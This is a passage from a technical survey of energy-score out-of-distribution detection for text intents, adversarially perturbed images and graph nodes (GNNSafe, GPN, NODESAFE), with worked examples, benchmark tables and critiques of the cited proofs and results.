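The energy score works on any classifier with logits, including text classifiers. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning*, applied it to a dialogue system that sorts users' requests into 150 known intents and must notice requests that fit none of them. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged requests that are truly unknown with the share of unknown requests that are flagged. On the larger version of their dataset, F1 was 44.9% with softmax confidence, 65.8% with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance and 69.6% with energy. Adding a small set of labelled unknown requests and a loss with one energy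 margin raised F1 to 74.1%. Liu and colleagues had found a one-margin loss less stable than a two-margin loss, but in this study the one-margin loss gave a higher F1 (60.0% against 56.9%) when the detector scored requests by softmax confidence. As on images, high temperatures didn't help, and values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. The gains are much larger than those on the image benchmarks, but F1 depends on the chosen threshold, so the figures can't be compared directly with AUROCs.

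### Deliberately perturbed inputs

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it slightly, often too little for a person to notice. Gursoy and Mansard altered ImageNet photographs with ten standard attacks, most of them limited to changing each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255, and measured how well detectors distinguished the altered photographs from unaltered ones. Energy had an AUROC of 54.6% on ResNet-50, 70.3% on RegNet, 59.6% on ViT-B/16 and 59.4% on Swin-T. Softmax confidence scored between 58.4% and 61.4%. To catch 95% of the altered photographs, the energy detector would also have to flag between 83% and 92% of the unaltered ones.

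Much of this weakness comes from the formula for the energy. If an attack changes an image's logits from 10, 2 and 0 to 2, 10 and 0, the label is wrong but the energy is still −10.0. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes might leave logits of about 6, 6 and 0, with an energy of −6.7, which the detector is more likely to flag.

Gursoy and Mansard's own detector combines energy with two other signals: how close the prediction is to changing and how much it varies when the image is flipped or cropped. It had the highest average AUROC on each of the four networks, but those averages were only between 62% and 72%. On RegNet, it was less than 2 points better than energy alone.

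An attacker can also aim at the detector itself and alter an image until it looks familiar. Energy gives such an attacker a smooth quantity to follow, since

$$\nabla_x\big(-E(x)\big) = \sum_i p(i \mid x)\,\nabla_x f_i(x)$$

which any attacker with access to the network can compute. For an unfamiliar image with one dominant logit, raising that logit by 3 lowers the energy by about 3. When Gursoy and Mansard designed altered images to evade their own detector, many of the images also evaded detectors based on energy, softmax confidence and the maximum logit, although they had not aimed the attack at these.

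Adversarial training, the usual defence for classifiers, trains the network on images altered to fool it, so that small changes to the pixels move the logits less. Krumpl and colleagues included such networks among their 56 and found them less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, with smaller gaps between logits. Among networks no more accurate than the standard one, those with lower accuracy were generally worse at detecting OOD images. The OOD images were not adversarially altered, so these results show the drawbacks of adversarial training but not how well it protects against attacks.

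The protection a detector gains from adversarial training should depend on whether the logits become less sensitive to attack faster than the energies of familiar and unfamiliar images move closer together. Suppose a detector using an ordinary network accepts images with energy below −10, and an attack lowers an unfamiliar image's energy from −7 to −12, so the detector accepts it. After adversarial training, the same attack might lower the energy by only 1. But if the threshold is now −5 and the image starts at −4.5, it ends at −5.5, and the detector still accepts it.

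## Energy scores for nodes in a graph (2023)

Wu and colleagues' method, GNNSafe, computes each node's energy from the logits of a graph neural network, then averages the energies over neighbouring nodes. Because the network uses message passing, a node's energy depends partly on its neighbours even before this averaging.

### How neighbours change a node's score

In a ring, a GCN layer averages each node's value with those of its two neighbours. Suppose that a three-class network would give each ID node of the first class logits of 9, 0 and 0 from its own features alone, and each OOD node logits of 0, 0 and 0. A node whose neighbours are both of its own kind then has an energy of −9.0 if it is ID and −1.1 if it is OOD, so the two kinds are easy to separate.

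An ID node with one ID and one OOD neighbour ends up with logits of 6, 0 and 0 and an energy of −6.0. An OOD node with two ID neighbours ends up with the same logits, so no score computed from these logits can distinguish the two nodes, although their own features are quite different.

Such mixtures are common in practice. *Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes* (Song and Wang, 2022) gives the example of a program that collects papers on artificial intelligence by following references. Because these papers also cite work in neuroscience and mathematics, the graph contains many nodes that fit none of the intended classes. Image classifiers usually receive OOD inputs only after training, but here the OOD nodes are already in the graph during training. Although they have no labels, their features reach the labelled nodes through message passing.

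Message passing can also help detection. An edge between two nodes of the same class always joins two ID nodes or two OOD nodes, so if 80% of a graph's edges join nodes of the same class, at least 80% join nodes that are both ID or both OOD. As Song and Wang point out, homophily in the classes therefore implies homophily in whether nodes are ID or OOD.

They tested the effect on Cora, using the entropy of the predicted class probabilities as the OOD score. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. A GCN detected OOD nodes far better than a network that ignored the edges. Deleting every edge between an ID and an OOD node improved the GCN's detection further, but also deleting the edges among ID nodes or among OOD nodes made it much worse. Removing the ID–OOD edges also raised classification accuracy on ID nodes, from 92.0% to 92.7% on Cora and from 81.2% to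 83.2% on Amazon-Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together. In practice, a detector can't delete these edges because the OOD nodes aren't identified in advance.

### Earlier detectors based on evidence

Before GNNSafe, the main detectors for nodes estimated how much evidence supports each prediction. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, count each labelled node as evidence for its class, with less weight the further away it is. Their method, graph-based kernel Dirichlet distribution estimation or GKDE, gives node $j$ the following evidence for class $k$:

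$$e_k(j) = \sum_{i \,:\, y_i = k} g(d_{ij}), \qquad g(d) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The sum runs over labelled nodes of class $k$. The distance $d_{ij}$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The OOD score is the *vacuity*, which measures the lack of evidence:

$$\text{vacuity}(j) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k(j)}$$

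With three classes and $\sigma = 1$, a node next to two labelled nodes has total evidence of 0.48 and a vacuity of 0.86. A node five steps from the nearest labelled node has a vacuity of almost exactly 1.

Vacuity can distinguish nodes that have the same class probabilities but different amounts of evidence. With two classes, a node with evidence of 20 for each and a node with no evidence both get class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but the first has a vacuity of 0.05 and the second a vacuity of 1. Zhao and colleagues found that vacuity was the best of their uncertainty measures for detecting OOD nodes, while conflict between classes was the best for catching wrong predictions.

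GKDE ignores the nodes' features, so Zhao and colleagues used it as a training target for a GCN that outputs evidence instead of logits. For testing, they trained on some of a graph's classes and treated nodes from the remaining classes as OOD. On Cora, vacuity reached an AUROC of 87.6%, compared with 80.7% for the entropy of an ordinary GCN. On Amazon-Photo, another co-purchase graph, it reached 93.4%, but only 64.0% without the GKDE target, so most of its success there came from distance to the labelled nodes. Distance is a crude guide because it makes an ordinary paper look unfamiliar if its part of the graph has no labels, and an unrelated paper look familiar if a labelled one cites it.

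Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, use the features as well. Their model, GPN, first processes each node separately. It maps the node's features to a short vector and estimates, for each class, the density of that vector among nodes of the class. These densities become amounts of evidence $\beta_c(u)$, which the model then spreads along the edges:

$$\beta_c^{\text{agg}}(v) = \sum_u \Pi_{vu}\,\beta_c(u)$$

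The weight $\Pi_{vu}$ comes from personalised PageRank. It is the chance of finding a random walker at $u$ if the walker starts at $v$, follows edges and keeps returning to $v$ at random. GPN treats a node with little total evidence as OOD. Since the weights for each node add up to one, GPN already computes one quantity per node and then averages it over the graph, as GNNSafe does with energies.

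Stadler and colleagues set out three requirements for a node's uncertainty on homophilic graphs and proved that GPN meets them under mild assumptions. A node without neighbours should be judged by its own features, with higher uncertainty for more unusual features. A node's prediction should be more confident when its neighbours' predictions are confident. Its class should be less clear when its neighbours' class predictions are uncertain or conflict with one another. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that GPN does not deal with heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes can reasonably have different uncertainties.

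The 2021 paper that introduced Graph Posterior Network (GPN) tested the energy score on an ordinary GCN, two years before GNNSafe. In detecting nodes from classes left out of training, the energy score had an AUROC of 83.2% on CoraML, a version of the Cora citation network, and GPN had 86.3%. On Amazon-Photo, the energy score had 79.6% and GPN had 92.0%.

The energy score failed completely in another test, which replaced the features of individual nodes with random numbers from a normal distribution. On CoraML, energy had an AUROC of 0.32%, so nearly every noisy node scored as more familiar than the ordinary ones. The noise is far outside the range of the dataset's usual word features, which fits Hein and colleagues' result that ReLU networks are overconfident far from the training data.

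GPN's evidence from each node's own features detected the noisy nodes with an AUROC of 100%, but spreading this evidence along the edges lowered the AUROC to 56.5%. This is not necessarily a fault, because relying on the neighbours let GPN classify 81.5% of the noisy nodes correctly, against 18.4% for the GCN used with energy. Whether a detector should flag a node with corrupted features and ordinary neighbours depends on whether its user cares about the features or the prediction.

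### Averaging the energies

GNNSafe starts from an ordinary GNN trained to classify nodes. It computes the usual energy, $E_i^{(0)}$, from the logits of each node $i$. It then updates all the energies together by the rule

$$E_i^{(k)} = \alpha\,E_i^{(k-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j \in N(i)} E_j^{(k-1)}$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, $d_i$ is their number and $\alpha$ is the weight on the node's own energy. Wu and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$ and two steps. The rule has no learned parameters, and it resembles label propagation, with energies in place of labels.

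For example, suppose a graph has five nodes, where a, b and c are ID and d and e are OOD. The edges are a–b, a–c, b–c, c–d and d–e. After the first step, node c's energy is half of its original energy of −3 plus half of its neighbours' average energy of (−8 − 7 − 2)/3 = −5.67, which gives −4.33.

| Node | Type | Neighbours | Starting energy | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
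| a | ID | b, c | −8 | −6.50 | −5.90 |
| b | ID | a, c | −7 | −6.25 | −5.83 |
| c | ID | a, b, d | −3 | −4.33 | −4.79 |
| d | OOD | c, e | −2 | −3.00 | −3.46 |
| e | OOD | d | −5 | −3.50 | −3.25 |

At the start, the ID node c looks less familiar than the OOD node e. The other five pairs of one ID and one OOD node are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. After one step, all six pairs are in the right order.

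The gap between the group averages shrinks, however, from 2.5 at the start to 2.44 after one step and 2.15 after two. Each new energy is a weighted average of old ones, so no node can end up outside the original range. The energies run from −8 to −2 at the start and from −6.5 to −3 after one step. Detection improves because the energies within each group move closer together faster than the groups approach each other.

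A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose energies vary independently within each group, with the same variance, and every node has four neighbours, all from its own group. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a node's new energy is half of its own plus an eighth of each neighbour's, so the variance falls to 1/4 + 4/64, or 31% of what it was, while the group averages don't change. If the averages are one standard deviation apart before this step and the energies are normally distributed, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.90. Real gains should be smaller, because message passing has already made the energies of neighbours similar.

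This reasoning holds only if most edges connect nodes in the same group. Sun, Ma and colleagues found in *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* that averaging scores can fail when edges between ID and OOD nodes dominate. A node with an extreme energy can also distort its neighbours' scores, a problem that *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* aims to solve.

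The method averages over neighbours twice, first in the GNN and again on the energies. The two operations differ when the neighbours belong to different classes. If one ID node has logits 9, 0 and 0 and another has 0, 9 and 0, averaging the logits gives 4.5, 4.5 and 0, with an energy of −5.2. Both nodes have an energy of −9.0, so averaging the energies gives −9.0. Energy propagation therefore only requires linked nodes to be both ID or both OOD, while message passing can make a node between two familiar classes look less familiar. The second round of averaging also makes a node's score depend on more distant nodes, up to four steps away with a two-layer GCN and two propagation steps.

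Too many steps make detection worse. In the five-node graph, all the energies would eventually approach −4.8, the average of the starting energies weighted by each node's number of neighbours. When Wu and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 64 on Cora, AUROC first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to energies becoming too similar. Values of $\alpha$ around 0.5 or 0.7 worked best. Smaller values give too little weight to the node itself, and larger values give too little to its neighbours.

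Wu and colleagues support the rule with a proposition that the update lowers a node's energy if the average energy of its neighbours is below its own, and raises it if the average is above. This follows directly from the formula, although the inequality in the printed proof is reversed. They take the proposition to mean that propagation can amplify the gap between ID and OOD nodes, but it shows only that a node's energy moves towards the average of its neighbours. If an ID node's neighbours are mostly OOD, its energy moves in the wrong direction, and in the five-node example the gap shrinks.

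### Training with outlier nodes

GNNSafe++ extends the method to cases where some OOD nodes are available during training. It adds the two-margin energy loss that Liu and colleagues used for fine-tuning on images, but applies it to the energies after propagation. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times this loss. Wu and colleagues chose the margins on validation data, from −9, −7 and −5 for ID nodes and from −4 to −1 for outliers. They chose $\lambda$ from 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The best $\lambda$ varied between datasets, and the choice had a large effect on the results.

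Using the propagated energies changes which nodes the loss penalises most. In the five-node graph with margins of −5 and −3, the starting energies would give c and e a penalty of 4 each, but after one propagation step the penalties are 0.44 and 0.25. Errors that the neighbours will correct anyway therefore add little to the loss, which comes mostly from nodes that still have the wrong energy after averaging.

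A natural worry is that the extra term could make the network a worse classifier. Wu and colleagues answer it with another proposition. If a model minimises the energy term, with ID energies below one margin and OOD energies above the other, then its class probabilities also minimise the classification loss. Their proof starts with the logits $f^\dagger$ of the best classifier and adds the same number to all the logits of each node:

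$$f_c(i) = f_c^\dagger(i) + E^\dagger(i) - E^*(i)$$

Here $E^\dagger$ is the energy from the best classifier's logits and $E^*$ is the energy that the extra term requires. The shift gives the node the energy $E^*(i)$ and leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged.

The proof shows that a network can satisfy both losses at once, which is weaker than the stated claim. Logits of (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0) both give an energy of −6.0 and satisfy a margin of −5, but they give different class predictions, at most one of which can be right. The network cannot learn the classes from the energy term alone, so it still needs the cross-entropy term.

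The argument also assumes that the network can shift each node's logits freely. This is harder on a graph than on images, because message passing makes the outputs of neighbours similar. If every neighbour of an OOD node has an energy of −9, the OOD node needs a starting energy of +3, which is 12 higher than its neighbours', to reach −3 after one propagation step.

The same shift weakens Wu and colleagues' claim about ordinary training. In their first proposition, they state that gradient descent on the classification loss will "overall decrease the energy" of any ID node, and they present the energy score as provably suited to OOD detection. But as with images, such shifts do not change the classification loss, so the loss cannot determine a node's energy. The proposition describes a tendency of training, with the exceptions already seen for images, and does not bound the difference between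 ID and OOD energies.

Graphs add another exception, because training on them can directly lower the energies of OOD nodes. Training on images cannot do this to OOD images unless they get into the training set. On a graph, the loss covers only labelled nodes, but their logits also depend on the features of OOD nodes within reach of message passing. A training step that raises a labelled node's correct logit will therefore often raise the same logit for those OOD nodes.

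### How the graph benchmarks create OOD nodes

Wu and colleagues tested the method on five graphs. Two of them have natural divisions into ID and OOD data:

- Twitch-Explicit consists of separate social networks of players on the streaming platform Twitch, one per region. The features describe the games a player uses, and the task is to predict whether the player streams mature content. The German network is the ID data, and the Spanish, French and Russian networks are the OOD test data. GNNSafe++ also trains on an English network as a source of outliers.
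- Arxiv is a citation network of papers, and the classes are subject areas. Papers from before 2015 are ID and papers from after 2017 are OOD. Papers from 2015 and 2016 are the training outliers.

Cora, Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS have no such divisions. Coauthor-CS links 18,333 computer scientists who have written papers together, and its classes are their fields of study. For these three graphs, Wu and colleagues created artificial OOD data in three ways. They made a *structure* shift by generating a new graph with a stochastic block model, which sorts nodes into groups and draws random edges with probabilities that depend on the groups. They made a *feature* shift by mixing the features of randomly chosen pairs of nodes. They made a *label* shift by keeping some classes as ID and treating the rest as OOD, as Zhao and colleagues had done.

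Only the label shift introduces new classes. Streamers in France, like those in Germany, either stream mature content or do not, and a paper from 2018 still belongs to one of the subject areas. In the terms used for images, the other shifts are mostly covariate shifts, so a rejected node may be one that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

In the structure and feature shifts and the Twitch networks, the OOD nodes are also in separate graphs, with no edges to the ID nodes, so averaging never mixes the energies of the two groups. This is the most favourable situation for propagation, and it leaves out the difficulty shown in the ring example. Only Arxiv and the label shifts have both kinds of node in one graph.

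### Detection results

All the methods in the next table use a two-layer GCN with 64 hidden units. Energy fine-tuning and GNNSafe++ also train on outliers. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Score | Twitch | Arxiv | Cora, structure | Cora, features | Cora, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 33.59 | 63.91 | 70.90 | 85.39 | 91.36 |
| Energy | 51.24 | 64.20 | 71.73 | 86.15 | 91.40 |
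| GNNSafe | 66.82 | 71.06 | 87.52 | 93.44 | 92.80 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 84.50 | 71.56 | 75.88 | 88.15 | 91.36 |
| GNNSafe++ | 95.36 | 74.77 | 90.62 | 95.56 | 92.75 |

Energy alone barely improves on softmax confidence, except on Twitch, where softmax confidence is far worse than guessing. Over the nine artificial tests on Cora, Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS, replacing softmax confidence with energy raised the AUROC by an average of 0.6 points, and propagation added another 4.0 points. Much of that second gain came from the structure shift on Cora, but propagation still added an average of 2.6 points on the other eight tests. Although the GCN already uses information from neighbouring nodes, its raw energies evidently miss a lot of the useful information in the edges.

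Wu and colleagues also replaced the GCN with other networks on Cora. In one of the three tests, a network that ignored the edges did about as well as the GNNs with propagation, so averaging the scores can partly make up for the missing message passing.

The AUROCs don't show how high the error rates are at the usual threshold. On Cora's structure shift, GNNSafe's FPR95 was 73.2%, compared with 88.7% for energy alone, so GNNSafe still accepted almost three quarters of the OOD nodes. Its FPR95 on Arxiv was 87.0%. Detection was much easier on Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS. On Amazon-Photo's structure shift, energy alone had an FPR95 of 5.0%, and GNNSafe reduced it to zero.

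The average for Twitch combines three very different results:

| Score | Spanish network | French network | Russian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 83.83 | 59.82 | 58.67 |
| Energy | 38.80 | 57.21 | 57.72 |
| GNNSafe | 49.07 | 63.49 | 87.90 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 80.73 | 79.66 | 93.12 |
| GNNSafe++ | 94.54 | 93.45 | 98.10 |

Most of the gain from propagation comes from the Russian network. On the Spanish one, GNNSafe is no better than guessing, but plain energy did worse, tending to rate Spanish users as more familiar than German ones. Smaller variation within the groups cannot explain this improvement if the group averages are in the wrong order. Propagation may have helped in another way, for instance by giving more influence to the energies of users with many connections.

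ODIN scored 83.8% on the Spanish network and averaged 67.4% over the three Twitch networks, slightly above GNNSafe's 66.8%, so GNNSafe does not lead on Twitch among methods without training outliers. Wu and colleagues' summary lists only 58.2% for ODIN on Twitch. For the Mahalanobis distance, outlier exposure and GKDE, it lists the results for the Russian network instead of the averages.

Training on outliers made the largest difference on Twitch. GNNSafe++ raised the AUROC on the Spanish network from 49.1% to 94.5%, with an English network as the source of outliers. The training outliers and the test data both differ from the ID data by region, so this result does not show how well the detector would handle a different kind of shift. On Arxiv, where the training outliers come from the two years after the ID period, GNNSafe++ gained only 3.7 points over GNNSafe. On the label shift for Cora,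 it gained nothing. Classification accuracy on ID nodes changed little in these cases, for example from 70.4% to 70.2% on Twitch.

GNNSafe beat energy fine-tuning on Cora, but fine-tuning without propagation beat GNNSafe by 17.7 points on Twitch and 0.5 points on Arxiv. Wu and colleagues therefore overgeneralize in their presentation slides when they conclude from GNNSafe's lead that propagation contributes more than training on outliers. The ranking depends on how well the available outliers match the nodes the detector will be used on.

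Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that AUROC improves by up to 17.0% over competing methods. This is a relative gain, from GPN's 77.47% to GNNSafe++'s 90.62% on the structure shift for Cora, or 13.2 percentage points. GNNSafe++ was trained on outliers, while GPN was not. Without outliers, GNNSafe scored 10.1 points higher than GPN on the same test, which Wu and colleagues report as a 12.9% gain.

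The results for some competitors look too low. In detecting left-out classes on Cora, GKDE had an AUROC of 57.2% in Wu and colleagues' tests, against 87.6% in Zhao and colleagues' own. Stadler and colleagues, who were also proposing a competing method, measured 82.1% for it on CoraML. The choice of left-out classes differs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 to 30 points. ODIN had AUROCs between 49.8% and 49.9% and an FPR95 of 100% on all three Cora tests, which is what you would get by giving every node the same score. GPN's AUROC on the feature shift for Coauthor-CS is also inconsistent, at 72.6% in the main text and 81.8% in the appendix.

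The comparison between energy and GNNSafe is more reliable because the two differ only in the averaging step. But Wu and colleagues give no standard deviations, so the smaller gains are hard to judge. Stadler and colleagues averaged their results over ten data splits, with ten training runs on each.

GNNSafe is also much faster than GPN. It scored the nodes of Cora in 0.015 seconds, while GPN took 40 seconds. A pass through the training data took GNNSafe 0.015 seconds and GPN 10 seconds. On Arxiv, GPN ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, though Stadler and colleagues had run it on the same dataset with a 64-gigabyte limit.

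The gains from propagation vary with how the OOD nodes connect to the in-distribution nodes. On Cora, propagation added 15.8 points for the structure shift and 7.3 for the feature shift, where the two groups share no edges, but only 1.4 for the label shift, where they do. On Coauthor-CS, the gains were 3.4, 1.8 and 1.4 points, in the same order. Amazon-Photo is an exception. Its largest gain was 3.5 points on the label shift, but energy alone had already reached about 98% on the other two shifts. On Arxiv, where both groups are also in one graph, the gain was 6.9 points. It was larger for later papers, at 4.7 points for those from 2018 and 10.7 for those from 2020.

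## Extreme energies and the size of the logits on graphs (2024 to 2025)

GNNSafe averages energies over neighbouring nodes. Because nothing limits the size of the logits, a node's energy can be extreme, and one such node can distort the scores of the nodes around it, even if they all belong to the same group. Two later methods keep the energy score but try to control the logits. NODESAFE adds penalties during training, and GeoEnergy changes the last layer of an already trained network.

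### How one node distorts its neighbours

Suppose an OOD node has four neighbours, also OOD, and all five nodes have an energy of −3. A detector that accepts energies below −5 rejects them all. Now suppose the network gives one of the neighbours much larger logits, so that its energy is −23. After one propagation step with $\alpha = 0.5$, the first node's energy is

$$0.5 \cdot (-3) + 0.5 \cdot \frac{-3 - 3 - 3 - 23}{4} = -5.5$$

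and the detector accepts it. The same happens to every other node in this position, so one bad energy can cause several wrong decisions. A node whose only neighbour is the extreme one ends up at −13.

Averaging still reduces the variance of the energies within a group, but a few extreme nodes can make the starting variance very large.

In *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (ICML 2024), which introduced NODESAFE, Yang and colleagues attribute extreme energies to the energy's lack of an upper or lower limit and to the logit shift, which cross-entropy does not prevent.

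The harmful extremes are OOD nodes with very low energy and ID nodes with very high energy. The paper's derivation appears to reverse this by attributing the harm to OOD nodes with "extremely high energy scores", probably because "score" there means $-E$. An OOD node with very high energy would raise its neighbours' energies, which helps with OOD neighbours and harms only ID ones. The derivation shows only what Wu and colleagues had already proved, that a node's energy moves towards the average of its neighbours' energies. It doesn't show how often extreme energies occur, so the case for NODESAFE depends on its experiments.

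### Two penalties on the logits

NODESAFE's penalties discourage differences between nodes in the length of the logit vector and in the sum of the logits. Write $\lVert z_v \rVert$ for the length of node $v$'s logit vector, $S_v$ for the sum of its logits, and $M$ and $\bar{S}$ for the averages of these over nodes. The penalties are

$$L_{\text{bound}} = \frac{1}{M}\operatorname*{mean}_v\big(\lVert z_v \rVert - M\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{\bar{S}}\operatorname*{mean}_v\big(S_v - \bar{S}\big)^2$$

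For example, one node might have logits 4, 3 and 0, and another 7, 6 and 3, with each logit 3 higher. If the two nodes have the same label, they have the same cross-entropy loss. Their logit vectors have lengths 5 and 9.70, which gives a length penalty of 0.75. The logits sum to 7 and 16, which gives a sum penalty of 1.76.

A training step on the length penalty multiplies all of a node's logits by the same factor, which changes the classifier's confidence but not its predicted class. A step on the sum penalty adds the same number to every logit, so the class probabilities stay the same.

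The total loss is the cross-entropy plus

$$\lambda_2\big(\lambda_1 L_{\text{uniform}} + (1 - \lambda_1) L_{\text{bound}}\big)$$

By default $\lambda_1$ is 0.001 and $\lambda_2$ is 1, so nearly all the weight is on the length penalty. Yang and colleagues found that the penalties work better when they are introduced after the network already classifies fairly well. Applying them from the start, when the logits are still chaotic, harms classification and doesn't improve detection. NODESAFE++, the version that also trains on outliers, adds the two-margin energy loss and computes the sum penalty separately for ID nodes and outliers.

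The sum penalty works against one of the original arguments for energy, which is that energy keeps information softmax discards. The only such information is the average logit, $S_v/K$ for $K$ classes. If every node had the same sum, the energy would depend only on the class probabilities.

With two classes, as on Twitch, meeting both constraints exactly would give every node the same energy. If the logits sum to 4 and have length $\sqrt{10}$, they must be 3 and 1 in some order, so the energy is −3.13. Detection is then possible only if some nodes don't meet the constraints. OOD nodes may well not meet them, since the penalties apply only to nodes used in training. But the penalties don't determine whether the energies of those nodes end up above or below those of ID nodes.

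### What equal lengths guarantee

Yang and colleagues state that if a logit vector has length $M$, its negative energy lies between

$$\log K - \frac{M}{\sqrt{K}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log K + \frac{M}{\sqrt{K}}$$

The lower bound is correct. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so $-E \ge \log K + S/K$. If the logit vector has length $M$, the sum $S$ of its entries is at least $-M\sqrt{K}$, which gives the bound.

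The upper bound is wrong for long logit vectors. With seven classes, as in Cora, and $M = 10$, the bound is 5.73, but the logit vector $(10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ has length 10 and a negative energy of about 10.0.

The mistake is in the proof, which uses Lagrange multipliers to find where the sum of exponentials is largest for logit vectors of a fixed length $M$. At such a point, the ratio $e^{z_i}/z_i$ must be the same for every class. The proof uses the solution in which all logits are equal and positive, without showing that it is a maximum. Other solutions exist because, for positive $t$, $e^t/t$ falls until $t = 1$ and then rises, so two different logits can have the same ratio. Once $M$ exceeds $\sqrt{K}$, or about 2.6 for seven classes, moving the equal logits apart while keeping the length fixed increases the sum. The logit vectors of confident predictions are much longer than this.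 For example, a seven-class node with a confidence of 0.99, equal logits for the other classes and a logit sum of zero has a logit vector of length 5.9.

The bound $-E \le \log K + M$ always holds, since no logit can be larger than $M$. For seven classes and $M = 10$, the energy must lie between −11.9 and 1.8. So giving nodes equal lengths limits their energies, as Yang and colleagues intended, but to a wider range than they state.

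The correction makes their method look more sensible. Among nodes whose logit vectors have the same realistic length, those with one dominant logit have the lowest energy and so count as the most familiar. If the printed bound were right, the most familiar would instead be those with equal logits, where the classifier favors no class.

Both bounds apply only to nodes whose logits have length $M$. The penalty encourages this length for training nodes but does not strictly limit it for any node, so an unfamiliar node can still have much longer logits and a much lower energy.

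### Results and replication

Yang and colleagues used the same two-layer GCN and the same kinds of test as GNNSafe, and added Pubmed and Citeseer, a citation network of 3,327 papers. The table gives results without training outliers, in percent:

| Test | FPR95, GNNSafe | FPR95, NODESAFE | AUROC, GNNSafe | AUROC, NODESAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, structure | 73.15 | 25.63 | 87.52 | 94.07 |
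| Cora, features | 38.92 | 23.08 | 93.44 | 95.30 |
| Cora, labels | 30.83 | 29.41 | 92.80 | 93.80 |
| Citeseer, structure | 74.72 | 57.89 | 79.79 | 88.40 |
| Citeseer, labels | 36.53 | 29.30 | 90.01 | 91.66 |
| Twitch | 76.24 | 47.00 | 66.82 | 89.99 |
| Arxiv | 87.01 | 84.27 | 71.06 | 72.44 |

Averaged over Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, FPR95 fell by 28.4 percentage points for the structure shift, 18.0 for the feature shift and 6.7 for the label shift, where the OOD nodes came from new classes in the same graph as the ID nodes. On Arxiv, where ID and OOD papers also share a graph, FPR95 fell by less than 3 points and classification accuracy dropped from 53.4% to 51.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the average energies of older and newer papers are too close together, and that a classifier with such low accuracy produces confusing logits.

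FPR95 often improved much more than AUROC, as one would expect if the ID energies became less variable. Suppose ID energies are normally distributed around −8 and OOD energies around −4 with a standard deviation of 2. If the standard deviation of the ID energies falls from 3 to 1, AUROC rises from 0.87 to 0.96, but FPR95 falls from 68% to 12% because the threshold no longer has to be loose enough to accept ID nodes with unusually high energies.

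The Twitch average hides a failure on the Russian network. NODESAFE lowered FPR95 from 94.0% to 25.8% on the Spanish network and from 90.8% to 24.9% on the French one. On the Russian network, which GNNSafe had handled best, FPR95 rose from 44.0% to 90.2% and AUROC fell from 87.9% to 79.4%. At least 5% of the German users, who are the ID data, were thus scored as less familiar than about 90% of the Russian users. This fits the two-class calculation, in which equalising the logits of ID nodes doesn't determine the energies of OOD nodes. NODESAFE++, trained with English users as outliers, had an FPR95 of 0.05% on the Russian network.

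Yang and colleagues also combined GNNSafe with LogitNorm, a training method that divides each logit vector by its length before computing the loss. The combination helped on some tests, lowering FPR95 on Cora's structure shift to 61.0%, but it raised FPR95 on Twitch to 94.1% and cut classification accuracy on Arxiv to 46.3%. They attribute the weaker results to the raw logits, which still vary widely in length after LogitNorm training. NODESAFE penalises that variation directly.

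Yang and colleagues removed the penalties one at a time to see how much each contributes. The table gives AUROCs for models trained without outliers. The Cora figures are averages over its three tests.

| Method | Cora | Twitch | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | 91.25 | 66.82 | 71.06 |
| Length penalty only | 92.57 | 86.23 | 71.86 |
| Sum penalty only | 69.25 | 65.42 | 61.54 |
| Both penalties | 94.39 | 89.99 | 72.44 |

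Yang and colleagues say that the sum penalty alone "does not significantly improve" detection, but on Cora it lowered the AUROC by 22 points. They suspect that logit shifts are hard to control when the energies are unbounded. That doesn't explain why the penalty made detection so much worse, because GNNSafe's energies are unbounded too.

Another possible cause is the penalty's formula, which divides the variance of the sums by their average. When the average is negative, so is the penalty, and training can reduce the loss without limit by spreading the sums further apart. Cross-entropy doesn't prevent this. When the average is positive but close to zero, the penalty becomes very large. Adding the length penalty would limit these effects, since a vector of length $M$ cannot have a sum larger than $M\sqrt{K}$. This would explain why the sum penalty helps only in combination with the length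 penalty. However, the code may use a different formula from the printed one.

These tests omit an obvious alternative, subtracting each node's average logit after training. That makes each node's logits sum to exactly zero without a penalty, and testing it would show how much of NODESAFE's gain comes from removing shifts.

Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *What Information Matters?*, reran NODESAFE as a baseline for their own method. The table compares the FPR95 from their rerun with the original results, averaged over the same tests. For Pubmed, these tests include only the structure and feature shifts.

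| Graph | GNNSafe, original | NODESAFE, original | GNNSafe, rerun | NODESAFE, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.63 | 26.04 | 50.53 | 29.23 |
| Citeseer | 60.03 | 43.22 | 60.85 | 53.38 |
| Pubmed | 39.27 | 22.91 | 37.71 | 50.17 |
| Arxiv | 87.01 | 84.27 | 87.90 | 86.45 |

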